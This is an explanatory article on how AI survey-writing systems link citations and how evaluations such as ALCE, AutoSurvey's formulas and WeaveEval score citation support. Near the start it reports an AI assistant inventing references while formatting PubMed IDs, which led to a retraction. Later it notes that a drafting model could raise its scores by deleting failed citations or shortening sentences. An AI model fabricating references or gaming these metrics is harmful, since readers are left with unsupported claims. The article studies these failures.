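A link is easier to check than a title, but a working link shows only that some page exists. *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a pharmaceutical journal article with 17 references. It was published by Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in published research. Five of the references do not appear to exist, including one that named a cofounder of Retraction Watch as its author. Three others had wrong links or wrong DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. To catch a wrong DOI, the checker has to compare the title on the page it opens with the title in the reference list.

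One of the article's writers told Retraction Watch that an attempt to check the references with ChatGPT "has not been constructive and has caused issues." This is unsurprising, because unless the chatbot searches for each paper, it is comparing the references with what it learned in training, and language models generate invented references that look plausible.

A 2026 retraction is more instructive because the linking step itself seems to have created the false references. On July 6, 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary on lymphoid structures in the ageing brain that it had published on September 29, 2025. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault Is It?"), the journal found citations that it could not verify. The authors acknowledged that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result before submission.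 The commentary had more than ten references, most of which did not appear in public databases. The authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to generate a figure.

A PubMed ID is the number of a record in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Reference managers have for years turned these IDs into references with a simple lookup, without a language model. A model that doesn't perform the lookup has to make up a plausible reference, which is presumably what Copilot did. If the IDs were correct, the authors had exact identifiers for real papers but ended up with references to papers that do not exist. TargetedRAG also starts from numbers, but it uses ordinary code to retrieve the record.

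The authors could have caught the errors by looking up each ID and comparing the record with the formatted reference. Few people seem to make such checks consistently. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an analysis that found the one-in-277 rate for the first seven weeks of the year.

### Real papers, unsupported sentences

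The table compares the four methods. The last column gives the support scores from Zhang and colleagues' test.

| What the model writes | System tested | If the cited paper is not in the collection | Does every entry exist? | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AutoSurvey | The nearest title replaces it | Yes | 93.6% |
| Number | TargetedRAG | The model has no number for it | Yes | 95.8% |
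| Key | SurveyWeave | The build fails | Yes | 97.6% |
| Full reference | Codex | No fixed collection | Not guaranteed | 85.8% |

With the first three methods, every cited paper exists as long as the database is sound, which is a reasonable assumption for a collection of arXiv papers. None of them guarantees that the paper supports the claim, and between 2 and 6 percent of claims lacked adequate support even though every reference was real. The differences between the systems are weak evidence about linking, because the systems also differed in how they found papers and checked the draft. For instance, SurveyWeave's agents reviewed claims against the full texts.

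When Wang and colleagues switched off AutoSurvey's retrieval, every reference was still a real paper, but the judge found that the cited papers supported only 60 percent of the sentences citing them. In some of the unsupported sentences, the model may have cited a real paper but got its contents wrong. In others, it may have invented a title that the program then replaced with a real one, and the finished survey doesn't show which of these happened.

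InteractiveSurvey does use the sentence to choose citations, by finding passages that resemble it. This also guarantees a real paper, but the passage may not support the sentence. "Neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models" would closely resemble a passage that reports the opposite result, because nearly all the words are the same. When Zhang and colleagues scored surveys that InteractiveSurvey had produced earlier, only 62 percent of the citations contributed to their sentences, and 31 percent of the claims had full support. Those surveys came from older models and paper collections, so the linking method probably explains only part of the low scores.

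## How is support for a cited sentence measured?

Checking every cited sentence in a long survey against its sources by hand would take days, so most evaluations use a judge model instead. Its rules come from a test designed for human readers to apply.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A reader puts "according to" and the name of the source in front of a sentence and decides whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to Okafor and Lind, a neural network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts on one river by a fifth" passes, but "According to Okafor and Lind, neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models" fails because they tested only one river.

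Formally, a sentence *s* at time *t* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The definition includes the time because the meaning of a phrase like "over 15 years ago" depends on when it is written.

The sentence must also make sense by itself, and many sentences in a survey don't. In "It reduced the error by a fifth," for example, the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore fill in the missing details from the surrounding text and test the resulting paraphrase, such as "Okafor and Lind's network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts by a fifth."

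The reader may use simple reasoning. In one example, the source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. This supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the source never gives his age.

In the experiments, five people judged each text in two stages. They first read it without the source and said whether they understood it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because readers who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the text. The annotators then saw the source and said whether it supported all of the information in the text. A text failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

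AIS doesn't test whether a sentence is true, so if Okafor and Lind made a mistake in their analysis, a sentence that repeats their result still passes. It also doesn't test whether the cited source is the original one, or the one the model used. "According to Marsh, a neural network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts on one river by a fifth" is also accurate, because Marsh mentions the result, so this misattributed citation passes.

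The test also may not carry over well to scientific surveys. The experiments covered chatbot answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Annotators could flag a source that required expert knowledge, and flagged items did not count towards the scores. Many research papers require such knowledge, so the moderate to high agreement among these annotators may not hold for those papers.

### From annotators to a model

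*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a program. Its benchmark, ALCE, tests how well models answer questions with citations. To check a sentence, the program uses an entailment model, a neural network that decides whether one text (the premise) establishes another (the hypothesis). The premise is all the passages the sentence cites, joined together, and the hypothesis is the sentence itself. The model outputs 1 if the passages establish the sentence and 0 if they don't.

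In ALCE, citation recall is the share of all sentences that their citations fully support, and a sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence, but Gao and colleagues didn't require the smallest possible set of sources, because human authors often add a second one for credibility. ALCE's automated judgments matched those of human annotators 85 percent of the time for recall and 78 percent for precision.

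A text can score high on citation support without being useful. Gao and colleagues tested this by using the first two sentences of the best-matching passage as the answer and citing that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, but the answers contained only 19 percent of the expected facts, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT's own answers.

Each passage in ALCE is 100 words long, so it is fairly clear which text the judge model should compare with the sentence. A citation in a survey usually points to a whole paper, so anyone adapting the method to surveys also has to decide how much of that paper to give the judge model.

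### AutoSurvey's two formulas

Wang and colleagues adapted ALCE's scores for AutoSurvey, and Yang and colleagues later used the same formulas for DeepSurvey. Citation recall is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} h(c_i, \mathrm{Ref}_i)}{|C|}$$

Here *C* is the set of claims in the survey, |*C*| is the number of claims, $c_i$ is the *i*-th claim, and $\mathrm{Ref}_i$ is the set of papers that it cites. The function *h* is 1 if the judge decides that those papers support the claim and 0 otherwise.

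Precision needs a second function, *g*, which decides whether a single paper matters to the claim. If $r_{ik}$ is the *k*-th paper that claim *i* cites, then

$$g(c_i, r_{ik}) = \bigl(h(c_i, \{r_{ik}\}) = 1\bigr) \;\text{or}\; \bigl(h(c_i, \mathrm{Ref}_i \setminus \{r_{ik}\}) = 0\bigr)$$

The first condition holds if the paper supports the claim by itself. The second holds if the other papers are not enough without it (the sign ∖ means "without"). Either condition makes *g* equal to 1. Precision is then

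$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \sum_{k=1}^{|\mathrm{Ref}_i|} h(c_i, \mathrm{Ref}_i)\, g(c_i, r_{ik})}{\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} |\mathrm{Ref}_i|}$$

The denominator is the number of citations in the survey. The numerator is the number of those citations that matter to their claim. If a claim lacks full support, *h* is 0 and none of its citations count in the numerator.

Take a draft of four sentences that cite five papers:

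| Sentence | Papers cited | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | A |
| 2 | A and B | Yes, and A alone is enough | A |
| 3 | C and D | Only together | C and D |
| 4 | E | No | None |

Three of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 3/4, or 75 percent. Four of the six citations count (A is cited twice), so precision is 4/6, or 67 percent. B doesn't count because it cannot support sentence 2 by itself and A is enough without it. If B could support the sentence by itself, it would count even though A is also enough. C and D both count because neither is enough without the other.

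Adding two false sentences with no citations, such as "Most flood agencies have replaced their hydrological models with neural networks," leaves recall at 3/4 and precision at 4/6. Wang and colleagues define a claim as a sentence with at least one citation, so the new sentences are not included in *C*. Under ALCE's rule, recall would have fallen to 3/6.

Deleting a citation can also raise the scores under AutoSurvey's definition. Without the citation of E, sentence 4 would no longer count as a claim, so recall would rise to 3/3 and precision to 4/5, although the unsupported sentence would still be in the text. AutoSurvey's citation check can have this effect, because the model may remove a failed citation but must leave the sentence unchanged. Some of the check's measured benefit could therefore come from unsupported sentences losing their citations.

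These scores exclude sentences without citations, which make up most of a survey. Yang and colleagues counted 0.25 citations per sentence in AutoSurvey's surveys, 0.29 in DeepSurvey's and 0.31 in SurveyForge's, so at least 69 percent of the sentences in each system's surveys had no citation. DeepSurvey's citation recall of 63 percent therefore applies to at most 29 percent of its sentences. Many of the uncited sentences probably didn't need a citation, but the scores would miss any invented findings among them.

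### WeaveEval's separate checks

Zhang and colleagues address part of this problem in WeaveEval, the evaluation they published with SurveyWeave in November 2026. A judge model extracts the factual claims, cited or uncited, from every page of a survey. It includes captions and tables but skips headings, hypotheses, recommendations and remarks about how the survey is organized.

The program then groups the claims by section and type and samples 120 of them, including at least one from each group. It weights each sampled claim by the number of claims it represents, so if 10 of the 200 claims in a group are sampled, each counts as 20. If the true share of supported claims is 95 percent, a simple random sample of 120 would usually give a result within about four percentage points of it. Averages over many surveys vary less than the result for a single survey.

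For each sampled claim, the judge checks that the extracted wording is faithful to the survey. It then reads 12 passages from the full texts of the cited papers, chosen with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. The judge can request 12 more before it labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted, unsupported or unassessable.

A claim that the judge labels partially supported, contradicted or unsupported gets a second, independent check against the full text of its cited papers. This keeps a survey from losing points because the search missed the right passage. Claims that pass the first check don't get a second one, so this step can only raise a survey's score. If a claim passes because the first 12 passages left out an important caveat, no later step will find it.

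The results go into three scores:

- **Factual accuracy** is the share of claims that their cited papers fully support. Partial support scores zero, the same as a contradiction.
- **Attribution completeness** is the share of required citations that are present and point to the intended work.
- **Citation relevance** is the share of attached citations that contribute to their statement.

Factual accuracy makes up half of the combined evidence score, and the other two make up a quarter each.

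The flood errors show why separate scores help. The sweeping claim about neural networks that cites Okafor and Lind loses on factual accuracy but does well on the other two scores because it cites the intended paper. The correct result that cites Marsh can pass on accuracy because Marsh's full text mentions it, but it should fail on attribution because Marsh is the wrong work to cite. A single score would hide these differences, as well as the gap in Zhang and colleagues' test, where Codex scored 96.5 on citation relevance but only 64.4 on attribution completeness.

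WeaveEval's citation relevance is easier to satisfy than AutoSurvey's citation precision. In the four-sentence draft, the citation of E cannot count towards precision because sentence 4 lacks support, but it can still count as relevant if E is pertinent and the sentence only overstates E's findings.

WeaveEval's factual accuracy score leaves out claims whose evidence lies only in papers that the software cannot obtain. Suppose that 100 claims have full support, 8 do not, and 12 depend on papers behind a paywall. With equal weights, factual accuracy would be 100/108, or 93 percent. If the 12 counted as failures, it would be 100/120, or 83 percent. Leaving them out is fairer to a survey that cites closed-access journals. But under the judge's instructions, a missing source normally makes a claim unassessable, not unsupported. A claim that cites an invented paper might therefore be left out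 of factual accuracy too, and the problem could then show up only in the other scores.

The two false sentences can now enter the sample. Factual accuracy concerns the papers a claim cites, so it presumably leaves out claims that cite none. Attribution completeness would fall because both sentences lack a citation they need, but two true sentences without citations would lower it by the same amount. WeaveEval detects missing evidence but generally doesn't search for evidence that an uncited sentence is false.

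On this reading, deleting citations can still raise the combined score. Suppose that all six sentences need a citation and that E is the work sentence 4 is about. Removing E raises factual accuracy from 3/4 to 3/3, which adds 12.5 points to the combined score. Attribution completeness falls from 4/6 to 3/6, which subtracts about 4 points. The combined score therefore rises by about 8 points, although the deletion is visible in a separate WeaveEval score.

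### How the rules change the result

The table compares four evaluations. *SurGE* is the benchmark by Su and colleagues. *InsightRAG* (2026) describes a survey-writing system whose evaluation uses AutoSurvey's definitions of recall and precision but a different kind of evidence.

| Evaluation | What it scores | What the judge reads | Credit for incomplete support | If the source is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
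| ALCE | Every sentence | The cited 100-word passages | None | A sentence without citations scores zero |
| SurGE, sentence level | Each citation | Title and abstract | Half a point if the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the sentence | Zero if the paper is outside the collection |
| InsightRAG | Claims and their citations | Usually a title, web address or similar entry | None | No support, unless another cited entry is enough |
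| WeaveEval, factual accuracy | Sampled factual claims | Full-text passages, then the complete text after a failure | None | Left out |

The same survey could get high recall in one evaluation and very low recall in another, even with the same formula, if the judges read different parts of the cited papers. Suppose a draft says that Okafor and Lind used twelve gauges, and the number appears only in their methods section. The sentence passes if the judge reads the full text but fails if it reads only the abstract. A judge given only the title would reject nearly every specific result, even if the draft reported it accurately. InsightRAG's prompt makes this likely because it instructs the judge not to assume any support that the entry does not clearly imply.

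How an evaluation shortens the source text can affect the score too. Zhang and colleagues also scored their surveys with DAS-Eval, an existing evaluation whose judge reads only the first 900 characters of each abstract. Abstracts in Su and colleagues' collection average 157 words, usually more than 1,000 characters, so the cut can remove the last sentence or two, where authors often state their results.

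Giving the judge more text doesn't always raise a score. Okafor and Lind's abstract might say that the network outperformed the hydrological model, while the results section adds that it did worse in the two largest floods. "The network outperformed the hydrological model on this river" would then pass with the abstract but might count as only partially supported with the full text. More text can also make the verdict less useful. Marsh's abstract is about rainfall radar, so a judge that reads only the abstract would reject the citation, while one that reads the full text would find the passing mention and might accept it.

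If a judge finds 80 claims supported, 12 partially supported and 8 unsupported, the score is 80 percent when partial support counts for nothing and 86 percent when it counts for half. Giving no credit for partial support suits readers who will repeat a sentence without checking it, because a sentence that is right in two details and wrong in a third will still mislead them. But it treats a small overstatement the same as a fabricated claim.

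Even an irrelevant paper can earn SurGE's half point, so a survey that cited only irrelevant papers could score 50 percent at the sentence level, while AutoSurvey's formulas would give it zero. SurGE also judges each citation separately, so C and D would probably get half a point each for sentence 3, although together they support it fully. If B and E also get half a point each and A gets a full point both times, the draft scores 4/6. AutoSurvey's precision is the same, but it counts C and D fully and gives B and E no credit.

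The precision formula also handles partial support badly. Suppose C establishes the first half of sentence 3 and D the second half, and the author then adds F, another good paper that establishes the first half. F doesn't count because C and D are enough without it, and C no longer counts because F and D are enough without C. Of the three, only D counts, so adding a sensible source lowers the draft's precision from 4/6 to 3/7.

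Gao and colleagues recognized that their formula can penalize a citation that supports part of a sentence. In their comparison with human annotators, about a third of the citations that the program marked irrelevant were acceptable. They describe an alternative by Liu and colleagues, who had people judge whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. Under that rule, C, D and F would all count. Gao and colleagues could not automate these judgments in 2023 because no existing model could identify partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. WeaveEval's judge has a label for partial support, but Zhang and colleagues give claims with that label no credit for accuracy.

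A support score depends on what counts as a claim. If a sentence reports three results and one is wrong, it scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim and 2 out of 3 as three claims. If each sentence counts as one claim, a long sentence has more ways to fail than a short one, so a drafting model could raise its score by writing shorter sentences without changing what it says.

Scoring whole sentences can also hide errors. Suppose one paper reports results for rivers and another for lakes, and a draft covers both in one sentence but swaps the two citations. AutoSurvey's formulas pool the cited papers. Together the papers support the sentence, so recall is unaffected, and each is necessary for that support, so precision is unaffected too. An evaluation that extracts the two results as separate claims, each with its own citation, can catch the swap.

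### Overlap with a human reference list

Some evaluations that report "recall" and "precision" do not measure support at all. They compare the reference list of a generated survey with that of a human-written survey on the same topic. Su and colleagues define recall in this sense as

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|R_{GT} \cap R_G|}{|R_{GT}|}$$

where $R_{GT}$ is the set of references in the human survey and $R_G$ is the set in the generated one. The formula gives the share of the human authors' references that the program also cited. Precision reverses the comparison and gives the share of the program's references that the human authors cited. The 40 percent that Yan and colleagues reported for SurveyForge is a score of this kind. *ReportBench* (2025) uses the reference lists of 678 published surveys in a similar way to test deep research agents.

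Suppose a human survey cites A, C, E and five other papers. The four-sentence draft cites A, B, C, D and E, so its overlap recall is 3/8 and its overlap precision is 3/5. These scores count E as a success although it does not support sentence 4, and D as a failure although sentence 3 needs it. Shuffling the citations among the sentences would leave both scores unchanged, but support would probably fall sharply.

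Overlap with human reference lists is still useful for checking coverage. A survey can be accurate in every sentence but miss most of the important work in its field, and support scores would not show this. Su and colleagues accept that human lists are incomplete and treat overlap as a practical measure of whether a system finds the central literature. However, their human surveys date from 2020 to 2024, so citing a newer paper cannot raise the overlap score, even if a reader would want it included.

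*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that human citation lists are not a ground truth. It tested search methods that used a paper's abstract to find the works the paper cited. One of the stronger methods found 46 percent of those works in its first 1,000 results, but only 15 percent of its first 20 results were on the human list. Some of the others may have been poor matches and some may have been relevant papers that the authors left out, but the overlap score cannot distinguish between them.

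Evaluations sometimes combine bibliography overlap with other measures. SurGE's citation accuracy includes a score for whether each cited paper fits the survey's topic. A paper in the human survey's bibliography automatically gets full marks for this, but the entailment model still scores its fit with the section and the sentence.

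## How well do current systems score, and why do the scores disagree?

Four groups have measured citation support in surveys that AutoSurvey wrote, and their results range from 28 to 94 percent.

| Test | Writer | Judge | What the judge read | Topics | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | 20 on language models | 82.3% |
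| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5 | Not stated | 25 in five fields | 44.0% |
| *InsightRAG*, 2026 | AutoSurvey's own setup | A language model | Usually a title or web address | 10 across computer science | 27.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Passages from full texts | 36 in computer science and machine learning for science | 93.6% |

The first three rows give citation recall, calculated with the same formula, and the last row gives WeaveEval's factual accuracy. Citation precision varied just as widely as recall in the first three tests, at 77.4, 34.2 and 25.6 percent. Depending on which paper they read, someone could conclude that AutoSurvey's citations are nearly always sound or that most of them are unsound.

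Any two of the tests differ in several ways: the model that wrote the surveys, the judge, the text the judge read, the sentences counted as claims, and the topics. Published experiments partly isolate the effects of the writing model and the judge, but give much less information about the other differences.

### The 2024 scores

Wang and colleagues scored AutoSurvey at four lengths, and its recall stayed between 81 and 83 percent. They also used the same judges to score human-written surveys. At 64,000 tokens, the human surveys had a recall of 86.3 percent and a precision of 77.8 percent. AutoSurvey was four points behind in recall and almost level in precision. At 8,000 tokens, the shortest length, AutoSurvey's recall was slightly higher than that of the human surveys, at 82.5 percent compared with 80.0.

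People often call AutoSurvey's citations "near-human" because of these results, but the judges rejected about one in seven citing sentences in the long human surveys. Some of those rejections were probably correct, and others were probably mistakes by the judges. Wang and colleagues did not check which, so the human authors' true accuracy could be higher or lower than the 86 percent these judges gave them.

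### The scores from November 2026

The highest scores come from the most recent test, in which Zhang and colleagues ran six systems with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. They also scored existing surveys that InteractiveSurvey and DAS, another agent system, had produced with older models.

| System | Factual accuracy | Attribution completeness | Citation relevance | Combined evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
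| SurveyAgent-HKA | 98.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| SurveyWeave | 97.6 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
| TargetedRAG | 95.8 | 89.7 | 99.0 | 95.1 |
| AutoSurvey | 93.6 | 84.0 | 98.5 | 92.5 |
| SurveyForge | 93.1 | 82.2 | 98.4 | 91.7 |
| Codex | 85.8 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 83.1 |
| DAS (older models) | 63.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| InteractiveSurvey (older models) | 31.4 | 17.0 | 62.1 | 35.5 |

The half-point difference in accuracy between AutoSurvey and SurveyForge is too small to show that either system is more accurate. With 120 claims from each of 36 surveys, sampling alone could move a system's average by roughly 0.7 points in either direction. The differences in attribution completeness are larger. About one in six of the citations AutoSurvey needed were missing or pointed to the wrong work, compared with one in ten for TargetedRAG, which wrote the whole survey in a single call.

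Codex, which searched the open web, did worst of the six systems. It scored lowest on attribution, with more than a third of the required citations missing or inadequate. Zhang and colleagues say this is because Codex does not collect papers on the scale that a survey requires.

A high evidence score doesn't guarantee a good survey, because a system can avoid citation errors partly by attempting less. Of the six systems, SurveyAgent-HKA had the best citations but the lowest coverage score, 79 out of 100, compared with 92 for SurveyWeave and 89 for Codex. It also came last for synthesis and new insight.

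### Changing the writer

The clearest evidence about the effect of the drafting model comes from the 2024 paper, in which Wang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey with three models. Recall was 82.5 percent with Claude 3 Haiku, 80.3 with GPT-4 and 78.1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Precision varied more, from 71.2 to 78.8 percent. Recall therefore differed by about four points across models of the same generation, far less than the 38-point drop between the 2024 test and the one by Yang and colleagues. MiMo-V2.5 is also newer than all three models, so it would be surprising if it were so much worse at keeping to its sources.

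The writing model is harder to rule out as an explanation for the high scores in November 2026, because nobody has published WeaveEval scores for AutoSurvey with an older model. The closest substitutes are the DAS and InteractiveSurvey texts, which scored 30 to 60 points below AutoSurvey for accuracy. Their lower scores show that WeaveEval's judge does not approve everything, and are consistent with newer models making fewer errors. But these two systems also had different designs and paper collections, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the model.

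### Changing the judge

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about judges in an appendix. Their main results use MiMo-V2.5 as the judge, but they repeated the scoring with three other models. The table gives recall and then precision, in percent. SurveyX and LiRA are two more survey-writing systems. SurveyX summarizes each paper with a template, and LiRA divides the writing among several agents.

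| Judge | DeepSurvey | AutoSurvey | SurveyForge | LiRA | SurveyX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 63.0 / 56.9 | 44.0 / 34.2 | 50.3 / 42.1 | 44.2 / 22.7 | 19.4 / 12.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.8 / 56.0 | 57.1 / 48.5 | 46.2 / 42.0 | 29.0 / 12.9 | 31.2 / 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.1 / 47.5 | 48.9 / 44.5 | 31.2 / 27.3 | 22.4 / 6.6 | 18.7 / 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 65.4 / 70.0 | 62.3 / 64.8 | 39.5 / 37.9 | 21.1 / 33.7 | 28.7 / 34.4 |

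The last row may also involve a different writing model. Its content scores for DeepSurvey are identical to those from another experiment in the paper, which Yang and colleagues say used MiMo-V2-Flash as the base model. Even without that row, AutoSurvey's recall varies by 13 points and SurveyForge's by 19.

The judges differ in how they rank the systems as well as in how strict they are. MiMo-V2.5 scored SurveyForge six points above AutoSurvey, while GPT-5 mini scored it 11 points below and Gemini 3 Flash 18 points below. A uniformly stricter judge would have lowered both scores and kept the order.

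DeepSurvey came first with every judge, which is good evidence that its lead is real, but the size of the lead depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues report a 25 percent improvement in recall over the strongest competitor, which was SurveyForge when MiMo-V2.5 was the judge. With GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest competitor was AutoSurvey, and the improvement was 8 or 11 percent. These smaller leads are about five points, roughly the standard deviation of DeepSurvey's recall between repeated runs.

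MiMo-V2.5 drafted the surveys for all five systems and also judged them, so any bias toward its own writing should have raised every system's scores. AutoSurvey's recall was nevertheless lowest when MiMo-V2.5 was the judge.

Even the most lenient of the four judges scored AutoSurvey 20 points below its 2024 score. The judges used in 2024 may have been more lenient, but nobody has had them score the newer surveys. A change of judge could explain much of the drop, but the published data do not show that it explains all of it.

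Zhang and colleagues compared two language models as judges on DAS-Eval, which scores citations, organization and presentation. On 31 surveys, a GPT model gave scores about half a point lower than a Qwen model did on a five-point scale, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. WeaveEval's citation scores have not had a comparable test with a second judge.

### Do judges agree with people?

All four groups collected human judgments, but three of them asked people about the quality of whole surveys. Wang and colleagues had experts rank 20 generated surveys. The correlation between the experts' ranking and the models' ranking was at most 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

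Yang and colleagues asked experts which of two surveys was better and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.65, close to the 0.70 among the experts. Yang and colleagues also found that content scores barely changed when the scoring was repeated. They did not run this test on citation scores, saying that earlier research had already shown the method to be informative.

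Zhang and colleagues had three of the paper's authors rate 25 SurveyWeave surveys for usefulness. The average was 4.28 out of 5, but the raters knew which system had written the surveys. In a separate check, rescoring six surveys with the same judge models changed the overall quality score by an average of 0.8 points out of 100. The scores are therefore repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

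Only *InsightRAG* tested whether a judge can tell if cited papers support the claims in generated surveys. The system it describes starts with one paper and follows citations in both directions. It accepts a new paper only if the paper fits the topic and an author has described how it relates to one already accepted. Each section of the survey can cite only the papers assigned to it.

For the test, the researchers took seven claim-citation pairs from each of 12 surveys, covering six systems and two topics. Qwen-Plus, a language model, read the full text of the cited papers where it was available. People then checked 24 of the 84 pairs. The next table includes these results and the main citation scores, which come from ten topics. SurveyGen and SurveyGen-I are different systems, and "plain model" means a language model without a survey-writing system.

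| System | Retrieved papers on topic | References matched to real papers | Citation recall | Citation precision | Pairs the judge accepted | Pairs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRAG | 95% | 99.6% | 85.6% | 63.0% | 13 of 14 | 4 of 4 |
| SurveyGen | 49% | 97.3% | 47.6% | 35.5% | 11 of 14 | 1 of 4 |
| Plain model | Not tested | 55.0% | 44.1% | 40.7% | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 |
| Deep research agent | Not tested | 89.8% | 30.2% | 26.4% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 4 |
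| AutoSurvey | 6% | 95.1% | 27.6% | 25.6% | 2 of 14 | 1 of 4 |
| SurveyForge | 14% | 97.9% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 4 of 14 | 1 of 4 |

The judge agreed with the people on 20 of the 24 pairs, for a kappa of 0.66. In all four disagreements, the judge accepted a citation that the people rejected. People accepted 13 pairs and the judge accepted 17. Despite the 83 percent agreement rate, the judge missed 4 of the 11 pairs that people found unsupported, more than a third.

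The sample is far too small to estimate that share precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to two in three. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, all four would be lenient by chance one time in 16. The people also accepted partially supported claims as well as fully supported ones, so a stricter standard might have produced more disagreements.

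Errors of this kind can have a large effect on a score. Let *p* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts by mistake. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = a\,p + b\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose that 90 percent of a survey's claims are truly supported. A judge with the error rates from this audit (*a* = 1 and *b* = 4/11) would give the survey a score of 94 percent. A judge that never accepted an unsupported claim but missed the evidence for half of the supported ones (*a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0) would give it 45 percent. These scores are close to the ones AutoSurvey got from Zhang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues. The example does not show that their judges made these errors, but it shows that judges with different error rates could produce a gap of this size from identical text.

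Lenient judges also make systems look more alike. The measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by *a* − *b*, so with the rates from the audit, a real gap of 10 points would appear as about 6.

### What the judge reads and what counts as a claim

A judge is more likely to miss evidence if it sees only part of the cited paper. WeaveEval's use of full texts should therefore make *a* high and probably explains some of the difference from the earlier tests. It is hard to say how much, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how much of each paper their judges read.

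*InsightRAG* comes closest to a comparison, since its main test mostly used titles and web addresses and its smaller audit used full texts. The deep research agent's result rose from 30 percent of claims in the main test to 10 of 14 pairs in the audit, and the plain model's rose from 44 percent to 11 of 14. AutoSurvey's fell from 28 percent to 2 of 14. The audit also covered fewer topics and counted partial support, so these changes cannot be attributed to the full texts alone.

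The plain model's result in the main test suggests another problem with judging citations by title alone. Only 55 percent of its references matched real papers, yet its citation recall was higher than that of AutoSurvey or the deep research agent, whose references were nearly all real. This is probably because invented titles often closely match the sentences that cite them. If a model writes that neural networks outperform hydrological models and cites an invented paper called *Neural Networks Outperform Hydrological Models in Flood Forecasting*, a judge that sees only the title has no basis for rejecting the citation.

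The tests also differ in which sentences they score. Suppose the flood survey discusses three experiments and then concludes, "Agencies with long gauge records have the most to gain from neural networks," citing all three. AutoSurvey would treat this sentence as a claim because it has a citation, and would fail it if the three papers do not establish it. WeaveEval's judge would probably classify it as the survey's own reasoning. WeaveEval excludes statements at least two steps removed from the cited evidence from its factual accuracy score, unless they directly contradict a cited paper. It also excludes statements of common knowledge.

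This rule is reasonable because a survey is supposed to draw conclusions that its sources do not contain. But a model is most likely to overreach when it draws broad conclusions, so excluding some of them should raise the score. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many claims they excluded under this rule, so its effect on the 93.6 percent is unknown.

### Topics and paper collections

AutoSurvey's very low score in *InsightRAG* probably has more to do with its search than with its writing. The test covered ten topics, including cryptographic signatures shared among several parties and video accessibility for blind viewers. A language model judged only 6 percent of the papers AutoSurvey retrieved to be on topic, so AutoSurvey had few suitable papers to cite.

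Among the four systems whose retrieved papers were checked, InsightRAG had by far the most relevant papers and the highest citation recall, SurveyGen was in the middle on both, and AutoSurvey and SurveyForge were at the bottom. InsightRAG also found 41 percent of the papers in the human surveys' reference lists, while no other system found more than 11 percent. Two PhD researchers later judged 90 of 100 sampled papers missing from those lists to be relevant. InsightRAG's advantage in citation support may therefore come largely from giving the model better papers. The other survey-writing systems used their own collections and settings, so the test does not show how they would do with the same evidence.

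Search may also explain part of the low scores in the test by Yang and colleagues. Only 5 of their 25 topics were in computer science, and the rest were in biology, medicine, psychology and materials science, with topics such as lactic acid bacteria, gaming addiction and solar cells. If the researchers kept AutoSurvey's original database of computer science papers, it would have contained little on most of these topics. When they replaced DeepSurvey's search with a fixed database, DeepSurvey's recall fell to 44.7 percent, almost the same as AutoSurvey's 44.0. However, their breakdown by field covers only content scores, so we can't check whether citation scores were higher on the computer science topics.

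Zhang and colleagues tested AutoSurvey under much better conditions. They left out topics on which their collection had little literature, added keyword matching to AutoSurvey's search, and used a current model. AutoSurvey scored 93.6 percent under these conditions. The test is a fair way to compare drafting methods, but a poor guide to how the original program would perform on a topic its database barely covers.

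A fairly cheap experiment could separate most of these causes. The researchers could have one old and one new model write surveys on the same topics from the same paper collection, then score every survey with both the 2024 method and WeaveEval. If the old model's surveys scored far higher under WeaveEval than under the 2024 method, that difference would come from the evaluation. If they scored low under both while the new model's surveys scored high, the change in writing model would be the better explanation.

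### How often do human authors get citations wrong?

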